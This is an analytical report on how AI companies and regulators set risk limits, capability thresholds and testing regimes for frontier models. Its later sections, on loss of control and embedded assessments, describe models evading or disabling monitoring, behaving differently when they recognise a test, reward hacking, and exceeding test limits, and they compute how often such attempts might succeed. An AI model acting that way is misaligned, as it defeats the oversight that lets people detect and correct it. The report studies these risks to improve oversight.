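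The harder problem is choosing the baseline. It could be a world without advanced AI, the world with all current models, or the world with competitors' models only. A company could even count models that it expects competitors to release soon. Stelling and colleagues found several companies measuring themselves against what others offer:

- Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario.
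- Google DeepMind added a provision in version 3.0 of its framework that lets it consider the increase in risk relative to competitors when deciding on a release.
- Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced, said the company might reduce its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection.

Critics object that many small increases can add up to a large rise in total risk. If each new model may add up to 5% to the risk from everything already on the market, 20 releases that each add the full 5% would raise total risk to about 2.7 times its original level without any company breaking the rule. The problem is worse if the existing risk is taken to include models that are expected but not yet released, because two developers about to release equally dangerous models could each point to the other's model and claim to add no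 risk.

The companies reasonably reply that refusing to release a model adds little safety if an equally capable one is already available. Criminals will use the existing model, while legitimate customers lose a useful product and the more careful developer loses business to a less careful one. Stelling and colleagues cite a version of this concern from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

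The argument that a new model adds little risk because a similar one is already available is strongest when anyone can download the existing model and run it without safeguards, since nobody can take it back. The argument is much weaker when the existing model is well protected. Suppose each of two equally capable models blocks 90% of the criminals who try to misuse it, and the failures are independent. If only one model is available, 10% of the criminals succeed. If both are available, those who fail on the first can try the second, and 19% succeed, so releasing the second model nearly doubles the number of criminals who get help.

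A fixed baseline would prevent risk from rising gradually from one release to the next. Companies could measure every release against the risk in a chosen year, or limit both each increase and the total. A company could still argue that its own model made no difference, but everyone could see how far the total had risen.

### What companies have said about their limits

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria. They gave each policy 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. One researcher gave an initial score, and others reviewed it for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

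Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk a company will accept, and the median was 7%. Stating the tolerance made up 80% of this score, divided equally among describing the unacceptable outcome in words, attaching a probability to it, and expressing both severity and probability in numbers. The process for choosing the tolerance, such as public consultation, made up the other 20%.

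| Company | Risk-tolerance score | Described in words | Probability attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 75% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 13% | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 9% | 25% | 10% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA | 3% | 10% | 0% |

All twelve companies scored zero for setting a fully numerical limit on risk. The researchers wanted a limit such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. xAI came close to specifying the severity by naming more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but it gave no probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also lacks a probability. Meta did best because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each hazard class.

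The scale is so demanding that a company that described its limit perfectly in words, but gave no numbers and no process, would receive only about 27%. The totals are therefore low mainly because companies avoid probabilities, and some companies did much better at describing the harm. The scores also measure published promises rather than conduct, so a company with a strict internal limit would get no credit for it. SaferAI had helped to write G42's policy. Several of the policies have changed since the study. The same researchers gave even lower marks for commitments to look for unknown risks.

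### Who should decide, and whether benefits count

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limit, because most of the possible victims are outside the company, which has an incentive to discount harm to them. Caputo and colleagues also say that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk society accepts, but they warn that companies may come to influence the officials who oversee them. There has been little sign of public involvement so far. In the SaferAI study, only Google DeepMind received any credit for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance, and it scored 10%.

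Governments know less than companies about what models can do, but this matters more for estimating a risk than for deciding whether to accept it. At Canvey Island, specialists estimated the risks and ministers decided whether to accept them. AI companies could similarly publish proposed limits, with their reasons, for a government to accept or change. This would be harder to do internationally, because a model released in one country can cause deaths in another whose citizens had no say in the decision.

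Benefits affect how much risk people tolerate. HSE points out that electricity kills people every year, at an individual risk of around one in a million, but saves many more by powering heat, light and life-support machines. Koessler and colleagues would consider benefits when setting a risk limit, so a more valuable activity could have a higher limit. Some safety guidance rules out considering benefits again once a risk has been found unacceptable. Otherwise, a company could excuse any breach by promising a large enough benefit.

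The main obstacle to weighing AI's benefits against its risks is measuring the benefits. Maritime regulators used company revenue in aviation as a measure of benefit to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death. Revenue would be a poor guide for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the world than to the company whose model helped make it. Caputo and colleagues would eventually like to weigh benefits against risks, but recommend focusing on harm until researchers can compare the two properly.

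Any comparison of risks and benefits should also measure both against the same baseline. If a company argues that its model adds little risk because equally good models are already available, it should accept that the model probably adds little benefit too.

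## Turning a risk limit into a capability threshold

Tests can measure what a model does, such as whether it helps a beginner finish a difficult task, but they can't directly measure whether it stays within a limit such as "no more than one additional attack every 1,000 years". Someone therefore has to work out which tasks matter and how much help would push the risk past the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend mapping the paths from a model's abilities to a harm, then looking for the level of ability at which the risk exceeds the limit. They would start with a few important scenarios, because mapping every path is extremely difficult for a technology with so many uses.

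### From a threat scenario to a set of abilities

In a hypothetical scenario, small groups with little training attempt a certain kind of attack. Analysts list the steps the attack requires and estimate how many of the groups that reach each step complete it.

| Step | Groups that succeed | What stops the others |
|---|---|---|
| Make a workable plan | 80% | Lack of knowledge |
| Obtain equipment and supplies | 50% | Money and legal controls |
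| Do the skilled technical work | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 | Lack of skill |
| Carry out the attack | 50% | Police, accidents and loss of nerve |

Multiplying the four figures gives each attempt a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. With 20 attempts a year, the analysts expect 0.002 successful attacks a year, or one every 500 years. The risk limit allows a model to add no more than 0.001 a year, so the total may rise to 0.003. The tolerable uplift, the most by which the model may multiply an attempt's chance of success, is therefore 0.003 divided by 0.002, or 1.5.

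Lack of skill stops nearly everyone at the technical step. Perfect planning advice would raise success at the first step from 80% to 100%, multiplying the overall chance of success by only 1.25. The obstacles to getting supplies and carrying out the attack have little to do with knowledge. But a model that improved the odds at the technical step from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,333 would use up the whole risk limit.

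The capability threshold is the smallest set of abilities that would improve the odds that much. Here it might be the ability to guide a beginner through the technical work and diagnose the mistakes that usually end an attempt. Reciting textbook facts would not count if groups with textbooks already fail. Analysts also have to consider combinations of abilities. A model that gave perfect planning advice and raised technical success by a fifth would also reach 1.5 (1.25 × 1.2), but it would look safe if they tested only technical help.

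Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons follows this reasoning closely. Anthropic considers the main barrier to making them to be scarce expertise, which perhaps a few hundred leading specialists have. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of those specialists.

Even with the threshold in place, testers could hardly measure an uplift of 1.5 at the real technical step. They would need a trial with about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,333. They therefore have to use easier tasks, at which more people succeed, and then judge how well those tasks represent the real step.

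Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 companies mostly asked only whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm. A company that does this might restrict any model that gives the slightest help with the technical work, even if the other three steps would still stop most attackers.

### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

A model can gain ability between tests as its developer trains it further and users learn to get more out of it. If uplift doubles every year and the tests are six months apart, uplift grows by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of two) between tests. A model that will reach an uplift of 1.5 at the next test therefore has an uplift of about 1.06 (1.5 ÷ 1.41) today.

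The developer needs an alert threshold at 1.06 so that it can prepare before a model reaches 1.5. The safety buffer between these two figures takes up most of the range from 1 (no improvement in an attacker's chances) to 1.5, so a model that improves those chances by just 7% sets off the alert.

Measurement error can use up the remaining margin. If the true uplift may be 10% higher than the measured one, the measured uplift must be no more than 0.96 for testers to be confident that the true figure is below 1.06. But an uplift of 1 means the model gives attackers no help, so even a useless model would set off the alert. Testing more often leaves more room for measurement error, as the table shows.

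| Time between tests | Alert threshold with exact measurement | If true uplift may be 10% higher | If true uplift may be 30% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 6 months | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| 1 month | 1.42 | 1.29 | 1.09 |

Wherever the figure is below 1, the alert is always on, and the developer should assume that any new model might cross the threshold before the next test. The figures also depend on how ability grows. If only the added help (the 0.5 in 1.5) doubles each year, the alert threshold for six-monthly tests with exact measurement rises from 1.06 to 1.35. A developer with only a few past results could easily pick the wrong growth pattern.

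Google sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its main capability thresholds, called critical capability levels. If progress speeds up and the gap becomes too small, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan may consist of more safeguards, but if Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, it may update the alert threshold instead. That makes sense if the original threshold was too low, but it also lets the company move a threshold after a model has reached it, and Google's framework gives no figures that would let outsiders check the decision.

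OpenAI similarly sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that it chooses in advance. A model that reaches one may have crossed a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether it has, or asks for slower and more thorough tests. The company's leaders can reject the committee's recommendations.

### How companies word their thresholds

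OpenAI has two capability thresholds in each risk category it tracks. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them even during development. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

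For cyberattacks, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

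Google instead defines its critical levels for misuse in terms of expected harm. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a measure of risk, so this threshold is closer to a risk limit without a number than to a description of an ability. Even testers who knew exactly what the model can do would have to estimate how many people would misuse it before they could apply the threshold.

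In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers the same four kinds of weapons. Another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade basic oversight and use details about its surroundings. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, distinguishes these levels from alert thresholds. An alert threshold indicates that a model may be approaching a critical level, whereas a tracked level is a separate threshold with its own assessment and safeguards.

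The table compares several thresholds for misuse, including one from Meta.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | Compared with | What the wording leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | How much help is "meaningful" |
| Google, critical level, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | How much added harm counts, and what is "severe" |
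| Google, tracked level, weapons | The same actors | The same world | Where "significant" harm becomes "severe" |
| Anthropic, known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | When a model can "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team without a leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | How well a model must "functionally substitute" for the specialist |
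| Meta, High, cyberattack | Depends on the scenario | What is feasible without frontier AI | When a model would "substantially contribute" |

A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, avoids the gradual rise in risk that comparison with competitors' latest models can allow.

### Where the wording leaves the decision open

Suppose a trial finds that 30% of beginners complete a laboratory task with a model's help and 20% complete it without. The uplift on that task is 1.5. Neither OpenAI's term, "meaningful" assistance, nor Anthropic's, "significantly help", is precise enough to settle whether this result qualifies. The risk limit in the invented scenario would settle it, provided that the task represents the real barrier well. Without a risk limit, the company has to decide what its own term means, possibly after it has seen the result and when a release depends on the decision.

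Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed company thresholds for cyberattack and found such words throughout. They warn that their meaning may keep shifting as models improve, so that the threshold never triggers the safeguards. They also found that companies often leave unclear whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert attacker. The GovAI review similarly criticizes Google's stealth threshold because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

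One reasonable defence of loose wording is that a threshold tied to a particular test could soon be obsolete. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and earlier in 2026 it replaced its fixed safety levels with a requirement to argue the case for safety. The defence is a good argument for keeping the choice of test open, but a weaker one for leaving open how much help is too much, because a company can decide that before it has any test.

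Some companies have tried numerical thresholds. Jackson and colleagues recount that an early version of OpenAI's framework suggested a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped this measure for unknown reasons. The AI coding company Magic refers to a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs.

However, a number isn't enough unless someone has derived it from a risk limit. In the invented scenario, a tenfold fall in costs might let groups with the same budgets make 200 attempts a year instead of 20. Even if each attempt was no more likely to succeed, expected attacks would rise from 0.002 to 0.02 a year, an increase 18 times the permitted amount.

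### Anthropic's test for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is more exact. A model can meet it in either of two ways, one of which is being able to replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, a model that could do all their work for $4 billion would qualify. It probably would not meet Google's threshold for automated research, which requires "approximately comparable" costs.

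The other way is to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing in a year and make training three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold increase in "effective" scale. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). On this scale, an 18-fold gain is only about 1.3 times the normal rate, although 18 is twice 9, and a 40-fold gain is about 1.7 times.

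The comparison needs a baseline from before AI did much of the research. Anthropic requires progress to be double both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase and that the trend will lead to further acceleration. Much of the uncertainty is about the cause. If a company hires more researchers, buys more chips and gives everyone AI agents in the same year, it can't easily tell how much of the faster progress came from the agents.

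A speed test may also come too late. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement includes one, which a model meets if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024 and this continues for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. A model meets the much lower High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may make sense for automated research but has not yet set any.

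### Starting from outcomes

Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* instead began with the outcomes the company wanted to prevent, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. It worked backwards from each outcome to threat scenarios, and then to the abilities that would make those scenarios possible.

Meta replaced that document in April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the same method. A model is High if releasing it could substantially contribute to any of the threat scenarios. It is Critical if continued development could make such a contribution, or if release could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

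Some of the scenarios have become broader. According to Jackson and colleagues, the 2025 scenario for attacks on corporate networks required a fully patched target with the best available protection. The new one requires only the protection typical for that kind of target, so a less capable model could meet it. Another scenario, which still includes a number, concerns flaws in popular software that would take expert teams at least a month to find.

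Meta argues that outcomes are a more durable basis for a policy because they change less than models' abilities do. In practice, its testers still measure abilities. Meta publishes only examples of the abilities they test for, partly for security reasons, so outsiders can't fully check how it derived them from the outcomes.

The outcome-based method is most useful for loss of control, where there is no attacker and no number of attempts to calculate with. Meta observes that many routes to such a harm pass through the same few failures, so it bases its thresholds on two of them: people losing the ability to assess a model before release, and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards. Human oversight takes the place of the technical step in the invented scenario, and the threshold is the set of abilities that would defeat that oversight. Nobody can calculate a tolerable uplift for this, so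 setting the threshold depends on judgement much more than it does for misuse.

### Tiers and safety margins in the EU Code

Developers that sign the EU Code agree to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. They may add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Where tiers don't suit a risk, developers may use other criteria to decide whether it is acceptable.

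Developers must also leave a safety margin when they make that decision. It should allow for gains in ability after the assessment, tests that understate the model's ability, and safeguards that people may get around. The alert thresholds calculated above cover the first two. The margin must suit the risk, but the Code does not set its size. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

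OpenAI uses a margin that it does not quantify. It may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence. It did this with its Astra model in August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This places the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, which is appropriate when measurement error is larger than the buffer.

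The rule that one tier must remain ahead may be harder to satisfy. The highest cyberattack tier in OpenAI's governance framework is worded the same as its Critical threshold, and in September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that threshold. The company therefore appears to need either a higher tier or a different criterion for cyberattacks.

The existing tiers may also not be measurable. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical threats repeats the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance" from its older framework. Testers can measure assistance, but someone must first set how much counts as meaningful before they can tell whether a model has reached the tier.

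### Whether capability is a good stand-in for risk

The main criticism of capability thresholds, which Jackson and colleagues share, is that they leave out attackers, defences and other conditions that affect risk. In the invented scenario, the tolerable uplift depends heavily on how many groups attempt an attack, because it equals one plus the ratio of the permitted increase in attacks to the number expected without the model.

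| Attempts a year | Expected attacks a year without the model | Tolerable uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 1.05 |

The added risk from a model with an uplift of 2 would be a fifth of the limit if there were two attempts a year and 20 times the limit if there were 200. With 20 attempts a year, the tolerable uplift would rise from 1.5 to 2 if better policing halved every group's chance of success, or if only half the groups could get access to the model.

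These conditions can change quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A threshold based on how attackers were operating in January could have been out of date by December.

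The usual reply is that a developer can measure capability before release, while risk estimates remain unreliable. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now. Jackson and colleagues would combine both kinds of evidence in a statistical model of how attacks happen, but they acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are sparse and much of the input would be expert opinion.

Companies also consider some of the missing factors later, but only once a model has reached a threshold. When a model reaches one of Google's thresholds for misuse, the company looks at how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. Google deems the risk from a model below all its thresholds acceptable, and Meta considers a model below its own thresholds safe for broad release without specific safeguards against these scenarios. If a threshold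 is too low, the company does some unnecessary work, but if it is too high, the company skips the later steps that might have revealed the danger.

The reply therefore justifies testing for capability, but not setting a threshold once and leaving it alone. Developers could publish the number of attackers, the defences and the level of access they assumed for each threshold, and recalculate the threshold when any of these change. If attempts in the invented scenario rose from 20 to 40 a year, the tolerable uplift would fall from 1.5 to 1.25. A model already on sale with an uplift of 1.4 would then need stronger safeguards, even though the model itself had not changed.

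## What tests each hazard class requires

After setting a threshold, a developer has to decide how much testing is needed to tell whether a model exceeds it. Aviation regulators face a similar problem with software. They base the amount of testing on how severe a failure could be, without estimating how likely it is.

### How aviation grades software

Engineers can measure how fast mechanical parts wear out, but software does not wear out. A faulty program fails whenever certain conditions arise, and nobody knows how often they will. Testing alone can't establish the failure rate either. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion flight-hours, testers would need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take some 340,000 years on one machine.

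Under DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, safety engineers grade a failure by its effect on the flight. The grade sets a level from A to E, and each level has a list of objectives that the developer must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
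|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | 30 | Every condition in a decision must be shown to matter |
| Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 69 | 18 | Every decision must go both ways |
| Major, with discomfort or possible injuries | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement must run |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| None | E | 0 | 0 | None |

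Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing. Suppose a program may open them only if the pilot has pulled a lever and either the left or the right wheel sensor detects the ground. At Level C, one test in which the reversers open is enough, because it runs the statement that opens them. Level B adds a test in which they stay shut. At Level A, testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests, compared with eight to try every combination. With ten conditions, 11 tests may be enough, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

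A software level in DO-178C indicates how much care the developer took, and DO-178C warns against reading it as a failure rate. Meeting the objectives for Level A does not prove that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

### What carries over to a trained model

Even when nobody can estimate the probability of a harm from general-purpose AI, its severity can still determine how thoroughly to test for it and how independent the testers should be.

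Aviation's code-coverage rules are not useful for testing general-purpose AI. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and almost any question exercises most of it. Running every line does not show what the model can do, because its abilities depend on billions of numerical parameters set during training. Aviation testers also check software against written requirements, and the developer must account for any code not tied to a requirement. This is not possible for a general-purpose model, because most of what it learns has no written requirement and nobody can trace each of its parameters to a purpose.

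Failure also means something different for AI models than for aviation software. Aviation software fails when it does something its designers did not intend, but a model can help a criminal write malicious code without malfunctioning.

Timing is probably the most important difference. The developer of aircraft software knows its level before writing any code, because the level depends on what the software does on the aircraft. A model's risk tier depends on its ability, which testers discover only by testing. A hazard class can therefore set the kind of test in advance, but the amount of testing has to increase in stages as results come in.

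### The EU Code's rules on testing

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter of the EU Code the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Under the Code, developers analyse the scenarios they have written for each risk instead of running a fixed list of tests for each hazard. They use model evaluations and what ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls "model-independent information", such as records of past incidents. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, evaluation continues throughout a model's life, so developers must also keep checking whether their safeguards work.

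The rules on elicitation are more demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities and to limit the chance that it deceives its testers. Their elicitation efforts must also match what likely misusers could manage and how people will normally use the model. Testers might give the model more computing time or better tools, reword their requests, or train it further.

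The number of attempts allowed at each task also affects the results. The institute's review mentions biological test results based on five attempts per task. If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five about 67% of the time. The 67% figure applies to a misuser who can recognise a correct answer, while 20% is closer for a beginner who can't.

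Developers must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, or if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply. One criterion for similar safety is that the two models perform comparably on standard tests (benchmarks).

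The second exemption saves a lot of repeated work on minor updates, but benchmarks have a ceiling. If two models both score 95% on a test because the remaining questions are ambiguous, the test can't show that one is much more capable. The comparison is useful only if the older model's score is low enough for a better model to score clearly higher. The first exemption is hard to avoid while qualified evaluators are scarce. They are likely to be scarcest in specialised fields such as biological weapons, where an outside check may be most valuable.

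### How Google and OpenAI add tests in stages

Google's "early warning evaluations" test a model against the particular threat scenarios behind each of its capability levels. What happens next depends on the level:

- If a model reaches no level, Google considers its risk acceptable without further assessment.
- If it reaches a tracked level, for significant harm, Google assesses the residual risk with safeguards in place.
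- If it reaches a critical level, for severe harm, the company also needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough to use in the way it plans.

This is the closest any of these policies comes to aviation's levels, because the company has to produce more evidence when the possible harm is more severe.

Google's tests generally need to be cautious because an outsider might work harder than its testers to bring out a dangerous ability. Google makes an exception for automated AI research because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into that than it does itself. It may therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence alongside the tests. This is sensible if the company measures that progress honestly, but outsiders have little means of checking whether it does.

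When a model scores high enough on OpenAI's automated tests, the company may follow up with what it calls "deep dives". These can include laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations and attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

Screening of this kind saves experts time but makes the assessment less accurate. Suppose the automated tests flag 90% of the models that are over a threshold, and experts correctly identify 95% of those they examine. Together they catch 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, compared with 95% if the experts examined every model. A developer could reduce this problem by setting a low score for referral and by occasionally sending the experts a model that the automated tests did not flag.

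Because results depend on the setup around a model, OpenAI also recommends that test reports specify which claim the test was designed to support. "This model cannot complete the task" is a much stronger claim than "this model did not complete the task with these tools in two hours".

### Tests for four hazards

The British government's AI Security Institute uses different types of test for different hazards in advanced models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In biology and chemistry, it compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. For cyberattack, it grades tasks by the experience a person would need, from less than a year for an apprentice to more than ten years for an expert. It measures autonomy partly by the length of the software tasks a model can finish.

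The table gives typical tests for four of the hazard classes. No common rule sets which results should lead to deeper testing, so the column for those results contains examples.

| Hazard class | Usual tests | Result that would prompt deeper testing | Who can run them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Expert-written questions, planning and troubleshooting of harmless laboratory work, trials comparing beginners with and without the model | The model matches specialists on written tasks, so testers need to find out whether it helps people in a laboratory | Developers and specialist firms for most tests, governments where the material is classified |
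| Cyberattack | Isolated tasks of graded difficulty, then simulated networks | The model completes expert-level tasks, so testers need to add realistic networks and active defenders | Developers, government institutes and specialist firms with secure computers |
| Loss of control | Tests of autonomy and ability to evade oversight, tests for deception or sabotage, review of the model's behaviour in internal use | The model could get around basic oversight, or takes a serious action that nobody authorised | Developers, and outsiders with access to training and internal records |
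| Harmful manipulation | Simulated conversations, controlled trials of whether people change their beliefs or behaviour | The model changes people's views substantially more than a suitable comparison, such as a human persuader | Developers and universities that can recruit volunteers and protect them from harm |

Fewer organizations can safely test for cyberattack capability than it may seem, because testers often lower a model's safeguards to measure its full ability and so need to keep it from reaching real systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. In October, the AI Security Institute described recent security changes to its own testing and the work that remained. A rule requiring independent cyber tests would therefore also need to set security standards for the testers.

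Manipulation tests carry a different danger because the model may mislead the participants. Testers can fairly safely study how a model changes people's opinions of an invented product, but the results may not reliably predict whether it could persuade someone to make a disastrous financial decision.

### Why loss of control needs evidence about tendencies

In a misuse scenario, a person intends the harm, so testers can assume that somebody will want to misuse the model and focus on measuring how much it would help them. In a loss of control scenario, the model itself starts the harmful action, so testers also need to know how likely it is to do so when it has the opportunity, which researchers call its propensity.

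Suppose a company gives a model ten million tasks a year, and 1% of them, or 100,000, give the model a chance to disable some of its monitoring. If the model tries on one in 10,000 of those, it will make ten attempts a year. If the company detects 90% of attempts in time, about one a year will succeed. A second model that has the same abilities but is a hundred times less likely to try would succeed about once a century, even though a test of ability would give both models the same result.

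Testing a model's abilities is still enough if the model couldn't get around even basic oversight, because the developer then has little need to know whether it would try. Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is based on this reasoning. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the misalignment risk and may consider the model's propensities as well as the company's defences. It can accept the risk if it finds the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that significant harm would require.

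A model's propensities are harder to test than its abilities. A few hundred test tasks would usually miss behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 opportunities. The model may also act differently if it recognises the test, as Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found in earlier work with OpenAI. Better elicitation only partly solves this, because a model that behaves well in a test may still behave badly elsewhere, whereas completing a task is enough to show an ability. Evidence from training and everyday internal use is therefore especially valuable, and the developer has most of it.

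### Assessors inside the company

Several companies have said they will give outsiders access to this evidence by letting them work in-house. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

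Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will ask whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions cover much more of a model's development than a test just before release does.

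Another of the four projects is narrower. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. An outside check is useful because any mistake in the tests could affect every model OpenAI assesses.

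Critics say the access is much more limited than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

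The restrictions matter most for questions the assessors did not know to ask. Assessors with access to a test can check its results, but they may learn only from an employee that the team dropped another test after an awkward result. An employee may not want to tell them this while the company is listening.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. They would cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. By that standard, projects of six weeks and four months are trials. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

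Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that a model should not be on sale. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to tell what its team could not examine.

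A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Proposals for common requirements

Embedded assessors still need the company's permission, and each company still chooses its own tests and levels. Several proposals from late 2026 would give governments more of this work.

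*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for the United States, goes furthest. Federal agencies responsible for standards, defence, intelligence and health would jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, but not manipulation. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to models and facilities, much as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do in their industries.

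The plan bases its hazard levels on those used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. AI has no formula like the one for radiation doses, so the agencies would have to decide which test results belong in each level. Checking the levels against past incidents would help them find mistakes. For example, if the models that broke into Hugging Face would have been placed in a level with light containment, that level would clearly be wrong.

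Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing before release, but only for the models that define the frontier. Microsoft proposes combining the developer's own tests, independent assessment and government tests, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. It also wants countries to agree on compatible test specifications and on qualifications for evaluators, so that one country could accept another's results. This would reduce the cost of repeat testing, but a mistake in a shared specification would affect every country that used it.

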